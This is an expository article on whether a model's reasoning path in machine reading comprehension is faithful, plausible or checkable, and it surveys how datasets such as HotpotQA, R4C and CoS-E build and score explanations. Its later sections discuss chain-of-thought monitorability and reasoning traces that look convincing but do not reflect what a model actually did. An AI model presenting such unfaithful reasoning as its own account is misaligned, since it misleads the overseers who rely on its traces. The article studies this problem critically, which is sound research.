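# Does Exposing a Model's Reasoning Path Make It Transparent and Checkable?

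## What does it mean for a model to expose its reasoning path?

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions from given texts. Researchers use it to test how well a program understands language, since questions can be about almost anything a text contains. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) explains that the text may be a single passage, several passages or a long document, and that the program may copy its answer from the text, choose it from a list or write it freely. The paper also repeats Burges's 2013 definition, which says that a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers can answer correctly, the machine can supply a string that those speakers would accept as an answer. This definition sets no requirement for how the machine reaches its answers.

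Many systems output an answer along with the facts or steps that supposedly led to it. Such a list, in whatever form, is a reasoning path. People tend to read it as a record of what the model did and, often at the same time, as a reason to trust the answer, but these are different readings.

### A question in two hops

Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020), in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, illustrate the task with a question asking when the father of the American wrestler Erik Watts (printed as "Watt") was born. The answer is 5 May 1939, and two sentences are given as the explanation. One identifies Erik Watts as the son of Bill Watts, a member of the Hall of Fame of the wrestling company WWE. The other describes William F. Watts Jr., born on 5 May 1939, as a former professional wrestler, promoter and WWE Hall of Fame inductee.

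Each of these sentences is a supporting fact, a sentence in the source text that someone has marked as needed for the answer. The sentence about Erik Watts contains his father's name but no date for the father. The date is in the sentence about William F. Watts, which doesn't mention a son, so a reader has to get the father's name from the first sentence and use it to find the date in the second.

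A question meant to require combining two or more facts in this way is called a multi-hop question. The Watts question comes from HotpotQA, a dataset of about 113,000 questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues built it in *HOTPOTQA* (2018) by having crowd workers write questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and mark the supporting facts. They call the item that joins the two hops a bridge entity. Their example is the question of when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. To answer it, one must first work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. In the Watts question, the bridge entity is Bill Watts.

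Even this tidy path is missing a step. The name is "Bill Watts" in one sentence and "William F. Watts Jr." in the other, and neither sentence includes the fact that they are the same man. A human reader infers this without noticing, from the nickname, the surname and the shared Hall of Fame. So the explanation lists two facts, but getting from the question to the date takes at least three steps, and a program could plausibly get the unwritten step wrong.

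### What the survey's definition takes for granted

Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas define explainability as a model's ability to expose the mechanisms by which it reaches its answers. They also phrase it as a question: how did the model arrive at the conclusion *c*, starting from the problem *p*? In the Erik Watts example, *p* is the question together with its text, and *c* is the date. They treat explainability as narrower than interpretability, which for them also covers tools that probe a finished model from outside. An explainable model, in their sense, is one designed to produce an explanation as it answers.

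Thayaparan and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A knowledge-based explanation lists the facts or rules that connect *p* and *c*, as the two sentences about the Watts family do. An operational explanation lists operations whose execution yields the answer, in effect a small program. For the Watts question, the program might find Erik Watts's father, find that person's birth date, and return the date. Readers have to run this program against the text to see the facts it uses, whereas the two sentences give them the facts but leave them to supply the reasoning.

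The question is about the model, but the definition of a knowledge-based explanation mentions only background knowledge that connects *p* and *c*. The two facts about the Watts family connect the question to the date whichever system answered it, and would do so even if a librarian had looked the date up. To treat them as an account of how the model arrived at 5 May 1939, we have to assume that the model used them, and used them in roughly the way a person would.

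Operational explanations look safer here because executing the program produces the answer. But each operation may itself be a neural network, and Thayaparan and colleagues mention work from 2020 in which some of these components did not do what their designers intended. They discuss this only briefly, near the end of the survey, as a related research problem. Their classification also includes systems in which one module selects the explanation and another selects the answer. In these systems, whether the answer depends on the explanation is determined by how the modules are connected, so the presence of an explanation does not show that the answer depends on it.

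Jacovi and Goldberg objected to this style of argument the same year in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They wrote that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify before anyone relies on it. For example, many researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weigh the words of its input, as a built-in explanation of its decisions, until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

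### Visible, plausible, faithful, checkable

Thayaparan and colleagues describe models that perform "transparent inference" by generating an explanation. Calling a reasoning path "transparent" can mean at least four things: that people can see it, that they find it convincing, that it matches what the model did, or that someone can verify it. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence, or no evidence, for the others.

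Visibility is the least demanding. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, define it as the availability of some piece of reasoning to an observer, and they class it as a property of disclosure. Something is on show. Whether it is accurate, complete or any use remains to be found out, though in their view most discussion of transparency in language models stops at this point. (They keep it apart, too, from monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what the model shows.)

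Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Researchers often measure plausibility by an explanation's overlap with a gold explanation, a reference collected from people. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) write in *Teach Me to Explain* that highlighted text is usually considered more plausible the more it coincides with human annotators' highlights.

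Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the process that produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, using the example of a finished model with a separate text generator attached. The generator is trained on explanations that people wrote, so its output may read very well, but nothing guarantees that it has any bearing on the model's decision. They then imagine a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, presumably worse than no explanation, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to be suspicious.

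An explanation can help users even when it misdescribes the model, so usefulness is not a reliable test of accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment. A system marks the input words that supposedly determined its answer. It marks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking marks and do better at their task, even though the marked words, by design, had nothing to do with any decision.

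A reasoning path is checkable if a person or program can establish that its steps are true, supported by the source and sufficient for the answer. This depends on the path, the source and the answer, not on the model's inner workings. A plausible path is not necessarily checkable. Li, Ma and colleagues report that a language model analysing a piece of code claimed that null characters inside a string would make the code reserve too little memory. A jury of three other language models, which had the code and a reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the shortage cannot arise. The analysis was checkable, but checking it required this basic knowledge of the programming language.

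### Right for the wrong reason, and honestly wrong

Suppose the text in the Watts example consists of only the two supporting sentences, which contain exactly one birth date. A model that has learned to answer any "when was … born" question with a birth date will return 5 May 1939 without working out who is whose father. A regularity that yields the right answer without the intended reasoning is called a shortcut. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa describe a similar case. A princess in a story escapes from a tower and goes into a forest, and the question is where she wandered after escaping. A reader might get "forest" just by looking for a place.

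Suppose the same model has learned, from examples that people marked up, to print supporting facts beside its answers. It prints both sentences about the Watts family. This path is visible and convincing, and it would match the gold explanation perfectly. Both sentences are true and in the text, and together (granting that Bill is William) they establish the date, so a reader can check the answer in a few seconds. But the path is unfaithful, because the model did not use the fact that Erik is Bill's son to produce the date. If asked when Erik Watts's mother was born, which the text does not mention, a model with only this rule would again answer 5 May 1939.

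This does no harm to a reader who only wanted the date, because the two sentences support the answer however the model got it. The harm comes when a reader takes the path as evidence that the model can follow a family relation from one sentence to the next, and then relies on that ability for a question where nobody checks the answer.

A path can also describe exactly what a model did without supporting its answer. Suppose the sentence about Erik Watts also gave his birth date, 19 December 1967, and a model always returned the birth date nearest to the name in the question. Asked when Erik Watts's father was born, it would answer with the son's birth date. If its path said that the question names Erik Watts and that this is the nearest birth date, that would be an accurate account of how it reached the answer, but no reason to believe that his father was born on that day.

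*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition in which Camburu draws this distinction, separating an explanation's faithfulness from whether it offers correct argumentation for the task, which does not depend on how the model decides. A faithful explanation accurately reports how the model reached its answer, even when the reasoning was bad. An engineer trying to repair the model would much prefer the wrong answer with the faithful path, because that path shows the fault, while the correct answer with the two borrowed sentences hides it.

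### Paths that a language model writes for itself

With language models, the path has become text that the model writes before it answers, called a reasoning trace or, in many papers, a chain of thought. The model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes each token from everything before it, so the steps it writes become part of the input from which it computes the answer. On the Watts question, a trace might note that Erik's father is Bill Watts, that Bill Watts must be William F. Watts Jr., and that the text gives his birth date as 5 May 1939, after which the model answers with that date. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, date the practice to 2022, when researchers found that prompts as simple as "Let's think step by step" elicited such text and that performance on reasoning tasks improved. Researchers soon began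 training models to write traces. One early method had a model generate traces, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. Current reasoning models write far longer traces and learn by reinforcement, and in prominent published recipes the reward depends mostly on the final answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward came from rules that scored the answer and the output format but did not directly score the content of the trace.

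Such training favours whatever intermediate text helps the model reach correct answers. Puduppully and colleagues point out that a trace can help in this way without being a valid derivation of the answer, let alone a faithful account of how the model reached it.

A trace comes before the answer, so the model can use it when answering, whereas supporting facts may appear beside an answer that the model reached without them. This order makes the answer more likely to depend on the trace to some extent, but it does not guarantee that the model uses the text as a reader would. The network does a lot of computation for every token, and it could in principle select the only birth date in the passage before it writes a word about Bill Watts. Like the two borrowed sentences, the trace would then be true and convincing without showing how the model reached its answer.

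Researchers have applied the older definition to traces. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining a faithful trace as one that accurately describes the model's internal computation. It adds that researchers have to measure faithfulness through the model's behaviour because nobody can observe this computation directly. That is perhaps a little too strong, since anyone can record the activations of a model whose weights are public. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. But these numbers aren't labelled. None is marked as the step from Erik Watts to his father, and finding such a step, if there is one, takes further experiments.

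A reasoning trace can be shown to users in different forms. Li and colleagues distinguish the raw trace from a processed version, such as a summary that the provider releases in its place, and from the explanation shown in an interface. A summary may omit the hesitations and reversals that a reader would need to judge how sure the model was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Li and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not measure it, since their experiments cover only activations and raw traces. Because of this risk, a user who sees a neat paragraph headed "reasoning" may have to establish both that the paragraph matches the trace and that the trace matches the computation.

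## How are explanation datasets for reading comprehension built and scored?

Someone has to produce a gold explanation before a model's reasoning path can be compared with it. The two sentences about the Watts family count as supporting facts because a crowd worker marked them, following a research team's instructions. What the team showed the worker and asked for affects both what a model learns from the marks and what it means for a model to match them.

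### Three formats and their writers

Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted them by format. Highlights are pieces of the input, from single words to whole paragraphs, that someone has marked as supporting the answer. Each supporting fact in HotpotQA is a one-sentence highlight. Free-text explanations are in the annotator's own words and may include knowledge that isn't in the input. Structured explanations are also in natural language but must follow rules about their form, such as consisting of a chain of separate facts.

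One of the review's examples comes from e-SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first sentence, a white race dog runs on a track, and in the second, the dog runs around his yard. The free-text explanation for the contradiction is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. No highlight could contain that fact, because it appears in neither sentence.

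People marked or wrote the explanations in more than nine out of ten of these datasets. Most were crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Experts marked the evidence for and against scientific claims in SciFact, and WorldTree's researchers wrote the explanations for its science questions themselves. Programs supplied the explanations in a few datasets. Those in LIAR-PLUS, for example, are the closing paragraphs of fact-checkers' summaries, scraped from the web. Careful explanations are harder to produce in large numbers. The first version of WorldTree, for example, has 1,680 questions, less than 2% of HotpotQA's total.

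The sentence highlights in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, were originally collected to make sure that each question needed more than one sentence. Other researchers later used them as gold explanations.

### How HotpotQA got its supporting facts

Yang and colleagues found in pilot studies that for most sets of paragraphs, it is hard to think of a sensible question that needs all of them. They therefore used a program to choose which paragraphs to give workers. It extracted the hyperlinks from the first paragraph of every article in the October 2017 English Wikipedia and built a graph with an arrow from article *a* to article *b* if the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. The subject of the linked article usually makes a good bridge entity, as Thom Yorke does in the Radiohead question.

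Many links are useless for writing two-hop questions. Articles often link to countries they have little to do with, and few workers could write a good question about the internet protocol IPv4. The authors therefore tested sample pairs from each category by hand and kept the categories in which a two-hop question was usually possible.

Three quarters of the time, the workers received a linked pair of articles. Otherwise they received two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things and wrote a question comparing them, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Some comparison questions had to have a yes-or-no answer, so that readers would need both articles. Reading about Iron Maiden alone is enough to work out which of the bands Iron Maiden and AC/DC is from the UK, but not whether the two bands come from the same country.

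After writing the question, the worker also marked the sentences that determine its answer, with both paragraphs still on the screen. Having devised the question, the worker would know which sentences they meant to combine, but could easily miss other ways for a reader to reach the answer.

The authors then sorted the questions by difficulty. They put 18,089 questions, most of which needed only one paragraph, into an easy training set. Their own 2018 model correctly answered 60% of the remaining questions with high confidence, and those went into a medium training set. The development and test sets contain only questions from the other 40%. In the usual test setting, the system receives the two original paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors, which a search program retrieved because their wording resembled the question. In a harder setting, it has to find the right paragraphs among the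 openings of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. The dataset is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, tests a question-answering system on 500 of its development questions.

### Scoring the answer and its support together

HotpotQA's scores rest on precision, the share of a system's output that is in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that is in the output. F1 is their harmonic mean. For answers the units are words, and for supporting facts they are sentences. To get a joint score for a question, Yang and colleagues multiply the two precisions and the two recalls before they compute F1:

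P(joint) = P(answer) × P(support)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(support)

F1(joint) = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

Suppose a system answers the Watts question with "May 5, 1939" and marks both gold sentences plus one irrelevant sentence. The answer is exactly right, and the support has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so the joint F1 is 0.8. Joint exact match is 0 because it requires both the answer and the set of sentences to be exactly right. If the system had answered just "1939", its answer recall would be 1/3 and its joint F1 would fall to 0.44.

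On the test set with distractors, Yang and colleagues' model had an F1 (out of 100) of 59.0 for answers, 66.6 for supporting facts and 41.4 for both jointly. For comparison, they had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions and mark its support, then scored the original worker against the best match among the new ones. The joint F1 was 82.6, but the joint exact match was only 52.3%. On nearly half of the questions, no new worker matched both the original worker's answer and choice of sentences exactly. Workers agreed less about the supporting facts than about the answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that marking support is more subjective.

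These scores don't depend on how the system found the sentences. In the paper's own model, one output layer picks the answer and another gives each sentence a probability of being a supporting fact. Both use the same lower layers, and training on the supporting facts raised answer F1 by about two points, so the labels do help the model answer. But a model that printed borrowed sentences beside its answer, like the one imagined earlier for the Watts question, could score just as high.

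*ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of scoring to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, most of which need no reasoning across sentences. It added about 11,000 pieces of evidence to some 4,000 questions from two English and two Chinese datasets. The annotators, graduate students in English or Chinese, were given each question with its correct answer and copied the shortest stretch of the passage that could support the answer. As a final check, someone had to be able to identify the correct answer from the question and the evidence alone. The annotators skipped questions that needed outside knowledge or asked about the main idea of a whole passage, so every answer in the dataset can be supported by quoting a stretch of text.

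ExpMRC scores each question by multiplying the answer's score by the F1 of the evidence. Under this rule, the system that answered "1939" would get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 instead of 0.44, if we treat its marked sentences as the evidence (ExpMRC counts words or characters). Cui and colleagues supply no evidence for training, so developers must find other ways to produce it. One of their baselines returns the sentence that shares the most words with the model's answer, and another returns the sentence that contains the answer. Both pick the evidence after the model has answered, and such evidence can still score well. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a text explanation need not reflect the model's inner workings, but they think it is still informative for users.

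### From sentences to triples

A sentence often contains several facts, so marking it doesn't show which one was used to reach an answer. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) discusses a HotpotQA question about a musician who died just before his band released its first album. The question asks for his former band, and the answer is Malfunkshun. One of the sentences marked as support calls *Return to Olympus* the only album by the alternative rock band Malfunkshun. The reasoning requires the fact that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but not the fact that it made this album. A system that marks the sentence gets the same credit whichever fact it used.

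R4C replaces the sentences with derivations. A derivation is a set of steps, each a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity. The annotator may use words that do not occur in the text. For the Watts question, the steps might be "Erik Watts / is the son of / Bill Watts" and "Bill Watts / was born on / May 5, 1939". An annotator who stopped there would again have skipped the step from Bill to William. The annotation instructions, meant to prevent such omissions, use the birthday of Barack Obama's wife as an example. They describe giving only Michelle Obama's date of birth as a bad response, because it leaves out that she is his wife, a fact that people know but an AI may lack.

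Annotators had to pass a qualification test open only to workers with at least 5,000 earlier tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. Only 45 of 256 passed. Three of them worked on each of 6,000 HotpotQA questions, for 30 cents apiece. Each worker first answered the question from a short list of candidates, then clicked on a sentence and wrote the triple it supported. The researchers discarded submissions with a wrong answer and kept only the questions that still had exactly three derivations.

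They then checked whether the derivations were sufficient. Workers saw a question and a derivation, without the articles, and judged whether they could answer the question. Three workers judged each of 7,623 derivations, and the majority said yes for 95.2% of them. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.263.

The two figures are compatible, because alpha compares the disagreement among judges with the disagreement expected if they had answered at random in the same proportions. Suppose 95% of all individual verdicts are yes. Two verdicts picked at random then differ 9.5% of the time. If two judges of the same derivation differ 7% of the time, alpha is 1 − 7/9.5, or about 0.26, although the judges agree on 93% of cases. (These proportions are made up, because the 95.2% counts majority votes rather than individual verdicts.) So the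 check is decent evidence that most derivations suffice and much weaker evidence about which ones don't. Development questions that failed the check were nevertheless removed, which left 4,588 questions and 13,764 derivations in the whole dataset.

A derivation could also be enough to reach the answer but misstate the text. Two experts from outside the team compared 50 steps with their source sentences, and both accepted 48. That is a good result for work by non-experts, but with so small a sample, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%.

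R4C's evaluation program scores a system's derivation by pairing the system's steps one to one with the steps of a reference, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. In the paper's worked example, the system has three steps and the reference has five. The best pairing gives similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, for a total of 1.9. Precision is 1.9/3 = 0.633 and recall is 1.9/5 = 0.380, so F1 is 0.475. When there are three references, the program uses the one with the highest total similarity.

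The similarity of two steps is the average similarity of their parts. The similarity of two parts depends on how many single-character edits turn one phrase into the other, regardless of meaning. If we divide the number of edits by the length of the longer phrase and subtract the result from 1, "is in" and "is located in" have a similarity of 0.38, while "is the son of" and "is not the son of" have a similarity of 0.76.

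Scoring against more than one reference reduces the problem with paraphrases. Inoue and colleagues scored derivations that qualified workers had written for 100 questions. Their F1 was 69.0 against one reference and 75.6 against three. The gain was larger for relations alone, from 55.5 to 70.0, because people phrase relations in more ways than they name things. In practice 75.6 is the ceiling, so a system that explained its answers as well as a good annotator would appear to get about a quarter of its explanations wrong.

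A mechanical rule scored 55.4 on R4C. For each supporting sentence, it takes the article's title, the main verb and the phrase that follows. Inoue and colleagues consider this score far below human performance and conclude that their task requires more than picking sentences. But the rule does no reasoning, and it still reached nearly three quarters of the human score when given the right sentences, so a middling score on R4C is not much evidence of inference.

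### Letting a program propose the chain

R4C cost 90 cents per question before any checking. A program can construct explanations more cheaply from each question and its known answer. These explanations are called silver or pseudo-gold to distinguish them from those that people provide.

Some programs only add information to human annotations. For instance, HotpotQA's supporting facts are marked but not ordered. *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (2019) infers an order by requiring each chain to end in a passage that contains the answer. In the Watts example, only the passage about William F. Watts contains the date, so it comes last and the passage about Erik comes first.

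*Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains* (2019) builds its chains without the human marks. According to a survey, *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a program finds the names in the text, works out which expressions refer to the same thing and builds a graph from the results. It collects all paths from the question to a sentence containing the answer, then ranks them by two rules of thumb, one of which favours short paths. As training material for HotpotQA, these chains were essentially as effective as the human supporting facts, and human judges found them similar in quality. This suggests that much of what HotpotQA's workers marked can be recovered by matching names, provided the program knows the answer in advance.

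For school science questions, generated reasoning chains are often the only ones available for training. *Exploiting Reasoning Chains for Multi-hop Science Question Answering* (2021) explains that gold chains are expensive and depend on the collection of texts people used to assemble them. It trains its retrieval component on generated chains instead.

Jhamtani and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Explain*, had people check such chains on a large scale. They started from QASC, a set of 9,980 multiple-choice science questions with one gold chain of two facts for each correct answer. For each question, a search engine searched 17 million sentences and retrieved 20 that matched the question and its correct answer. The program then looked for sentences to pair with each of these. The second sentence had to share a word with the question or answer that the first sentence lacked, and it had to share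 another word with the first sentence that was not in the question or answer. This other word links the two sentences. For example, "sparks" links "static electricity can cause sparks" to "sparks can start a forest fire", and together the two sentences explain why static electricity can cause a forest fire.

The program kept up to ten pairs per question, 98,780 in all, and three crowd workers judged each pair. They could accept the two facts as a reasonable chain or choose among several ways of rejecting it, for example because one of the facts was enough by itself. Only 25,947 pairs, or 26%, came out as valid. Among the rejected ones is an explanation of why sponges eat krill and plankton: whales eat krill and plankton, which are tiny animals, and sponges contain microscopic animals. The words overlap nicely, but the conclusion does not follow. (A valid pair for the same question says that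 filter feeders eat krill and plankton, and that sponges are filter feeders.)

The workers' verdicts are rough. Two workers agreed 74% of the time on whether a chain was valid, and Fleiss's kappa, an agreement measure much like alpha, was 0.37. Jhamtani and Clark counted every chain without a majority verdict as invalid. Even so, word overlap clearly did worse here than name matching did on HotpotQA, probably because the program had to search 17 million separate sentences instead of a few paragraphs that contain the answer. It found no valid chain for about a quarter of the test questions.

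Unlike most others, the resulting dataset, eQASC, contains many bad explanations. Jhamtani and Clark trained a classifier on both the good and the bad explanations. It ranked a valid explanation first for 55% of the test questions, compared with 47% for the search engine's ranking and a possible maximum of 76%.

### Free text and its failures

Commonsense questions usually come without a passage, so annotators can mark only the question and must write the explanation themselves. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected such explanations in CoS-E, a dataset covering CommonsenseQA, which is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Workers saw the question, the choices and the correct answer, highlighted the relevant words in the question, and wrote a short explanation. The web page rejected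 explanations that were shorter than four words or copied from the question or the choices. Only one worker annotated each question, so nobody compared explanations.

CoS-E's creators admitted that many of the explanations were still noisy after these checks. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that in the later of the dataset's two versions, the four-word sentence "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" appears 529 times, "health complications" 134 times, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" 522 times. Together these make up about 11% of the 10,962 explanations. Others are gibberish, such as "american horror comedy film directed" for a question about a girl who thinks that boys have cooties. For *COPA-SSE* (2022), one author read a random sample of 1,200 CoS-E explanations and found only a small fraction relevant and thorough enough to accept.

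The explanations were noisy, but they helped models answer. When Rajani and colleagues trained a classifier with the human explanations, its accuracy on the development set rose from 63.8% to 65.5%. When they also supplied the human explanations at test time, accuracy rose to 89.8%. It was still 84.5% when they withheld the question, so the classifier was evidently getting the answer from the explanation. The explanation writers knew the correct answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it. Rajani and colleagues therefore call this comparison unfair and offer it only as an upper bound.

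In 2021 another team published ECQA, with new explanations for the same questions. According to *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), CoS-E's writers mostly just combined the question with the correct answer, whereas ECQA's writers added background knowledge. ECQA's explanations are also contrastive, meaning they give reasons against the wrong choices as well as for the right one. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) quotes an explanation from each dataset for a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The answer is "meow". CoS-E's explanation is that the cat is a small carnivorous mammal, which is true but irrelevant. ECQA's is that a cat communicates by meowing, not by sleeping all day, shedding fur or living many years, and that it "cannot see the king".

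The ECQA explanation is much better, but its last claim is false, since nothing prevents a cat from seeing a king. The writer had to refute every choice marked wrong, but some CommonsenseQA questions have several correct or nearly identical choices, as *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* notes. For those questions, the requirement pushes annotators to write something untrue. Researchers seem to have accepted this problem, since *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) uses ECQA instead of CoS-E, which it describes as too noisy.

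Some newer datasets include explanations written by language models. *ACORN* (2024) contains 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. People wrote some of them, GPT-3.5 (a language model from OpenAI) polished the wording of others, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest while answering the questions. *ACORN* reports irrelevant information in some of the generated text. To validate the dataset, raters scored every explanation, both overall and on separate aspects of quality. Such ratings measure plausibility. They can show that GPT-3.5 explained well why a cat meows, but the raters could not see how it arrived at the answer "meow".

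### Enough evidence, or all of it

Annotators produce different data when asked for enough evidence to establish the answer than when asked for all the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate this with a film review that calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. The two quoted words are enough to show that the review is negative, but a comprehensive highlight would also include the part about wasting words. Most instructions encourage annotators to mark something short and sufficient, and a highlight that leaves out redundant evidence is still a valid explanation. Researchers ask for comprehensive highlights mainly because some tests of faithfulness need them.

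This choice affects scores. Suppose two sentences in a passage each establish the answer, and an annotator who was asked only for enough evidence to support the answer marked one of them. A system that marks both has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A system that marks only the other sentence scores 0, even though its explanation is just as good.

Once a dataset is built, it is hard to tell which kind of highlight it contains. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite two teams that disagreed about whether the highlights in FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, are comprehensive. Both teams had relied on general descriptions of how the dataset was collected. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore recommend that dataset builders publish their instructions word for word.

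Some answers depend on information missing from the text, which annotators cannot highlight. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second says that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The correct label is "neutral" because the first sentence doesn't say whether he is running. Annotators highlighted words in the second sentence, but the reason for the label is what the first sentence omits. The same problem would arise with any reading-comprehension question that the text leaves unanswered.

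Instructions also affect style. The e-SNLI team considered formulaic explanations uninformative, so it listed 56 templates and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that closely resembled one. Later work still found that the explanations largely followed 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović think the task itself leads to templates, since there are only so many ways to say why one sentence follows from another. They advise researchers to run a pilot study first and, if people's explanations share a structure, to build it into the format.

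Even careful annotators with identical instructions will differ, because many answers have more than one good explanation. In eQASC, correct answers have an average of 2.6 valid chains, all from the same collection of sentences. A system can therefore lose credit for a sound chain if the only reference is a different one. R4C has three references per question. ExpMRC has at least two, from annotators who could not see each other's choices. COPA-SSE has up to nine for each of its 1,500 commonsense questions and deliberately includes poor ones as negative examples. HotpotQA, by far the largest of these datasets, has only one reference per question.

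### Explaining an answer one already has

HotpotQA's workers marked the supporting facts for questions they had written themselves. The annotators of ExpMRC and CoS-E read the correct answer before explaining it, and eQASC included the correct answer in its search query. R4C's workers had to answer before explaining, but the interface had already highlighted HotpotQA's supporting facts, and R4C discarded the derivations of workers who answered incorrectly.

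Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that annotators who explain someone else's answer may not believe it. An unsure annotator's explanation is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend that the same person supply both the answer and the explanation, or at least that the annotator say whether they agree with the answer. CoS-E contains traces of such doubt. In many cases, workers justified the given answer by ruling out the other choices, which Rajani and colleagues took as a sign that many of the questions are hard even for people to reason about.

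Even an annotator who believes the answer can only write a justification, which gives reasons a person would accept the answer but doesn't record how any model reached it. Dataset builders have not always distinguished the two. Rajani and colleagues introduce explanations as a way to put into words the reasoning that models learn in training. But their workers had to explain why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, when that output came from the answer key rather than a model.

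## What kinds of reasoning do the recorded steps capture?

A step in a gold explanation can be a fact copied from the text, a change in the world that the text describes, an operation on earlier results, or general knowledge that is not in the text. Each kind of step has to be checked differently. A reader can check "born on 5 May 1939" against the source, but has no passage to check "to add means to increase", a step from a science dataset, against.

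### Looking up and linking facts

Answering a question takes more than one step even when a single sentence contains the answer. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) breaks such answers into steps, using questions from Google's Natural Questions dataset. One question is who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*. The annotator picks the sentence that names Hayao Miyazaki as its writer and director, then marks that the question and the sentence refer to the same film, a relation Lamm and colleagues call referential equality. A program then replaces the matched phrases with X and the answer with the placeholder ANSWER. The result is an entailment: if ANSWER wrote and directed the film X, then ANSWER wrote X.

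Referential equality usually has to link different wordings. In a sample of 100 matched pairs, only 12% had the same wording on both sides, and sometimes the sentence contains just "it". The missing step from "Bill Watts" to "William F. Watts Jr." is also a case of referential equality, but HotpotQA's workers could only mark sentences, so they had no way to record it. QED would not cover the Watts question either, because its explanations are limited to one sentence. Of the questions with a correct short answer, 77% had a valid explanation in this format. One exception was the question of where a film crew shot *And Then There Were None*, because the passage spreads the locations over several sentences.

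There is a definite answer to whether "it" refers to the film, and the three annotators, who also wrote the paper, mostly matched the same phrases, with an average F1 of 84.1. They agreed less on which questions fit the format. On 100 shared examples, they agreed 73.9% of the time on whether the passage answered the question and, if so, whether one sentence was enough to explain the answer.

The format does not record why the entailment holds. For a question about the number of seats in the University of Michigan's stadium, the passage gives an official capacity of 107,601, and the explanation equates capacity with the number of seats. That assumption is sensible but would fail for a stadium with standing room, and the format cannot record this condition. Nor can it record rejected answers. The passage about *Howl's Moving Castle* also mentions Diana Wynne Jones, who wrote the novel, and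 readers have to notice the word "film" in the question to see why she isn't the answer.

Longer factoid explanations consist mostly of linked lookups. Thayaparan and colleagues write that in tasks where the answer is in the text, multi-hop reasoning often means finding a bridge entity or comparing information from different passages. With a bridge entity, the second lookup depends on the first. If a question asks when someone's father was born, identifying the wrong father leads to the wrong birth date. In a comparison, the lookups are independent. To decide whether *Charley and the Angel* or *The Boatniks* came out first, one finds both release dates and picks the earlier one.

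When a question asks which of two films is earlier, both dates and the comparison between them can be definitively checked. But a list of supporting facts contains only the sentences with the dates, so a system that found both dates and then picked the later film would show the same path as one that picked the right film.

### Reading about processes

Researchers use "procedural" in two senses. It can describe a text about a process, such as photosynthesis, in which the reader has to follow what changes. It can also describe an operational explanation, in which the procedure is itself the explanation.

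For reading about processes, Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text*, built ProPara, which has 488 short paragraphs about 183 scientific processes. Crowd workers wrote the paragraphs. Each comes with a grid that shows where every participant is after every sentence, or that it does not exist. A paragraph with *m* sentences and *n* participants has a grid of (*m* + 1) × *n* cells, because there is an extra row for the state before the process starts. This is their simplified example, with "?" for an unknown location and "–" for something that doesn't exist:

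| After the sentence | Water | Light | CO2 | Mixture | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | soil | sun | ? | – | – |
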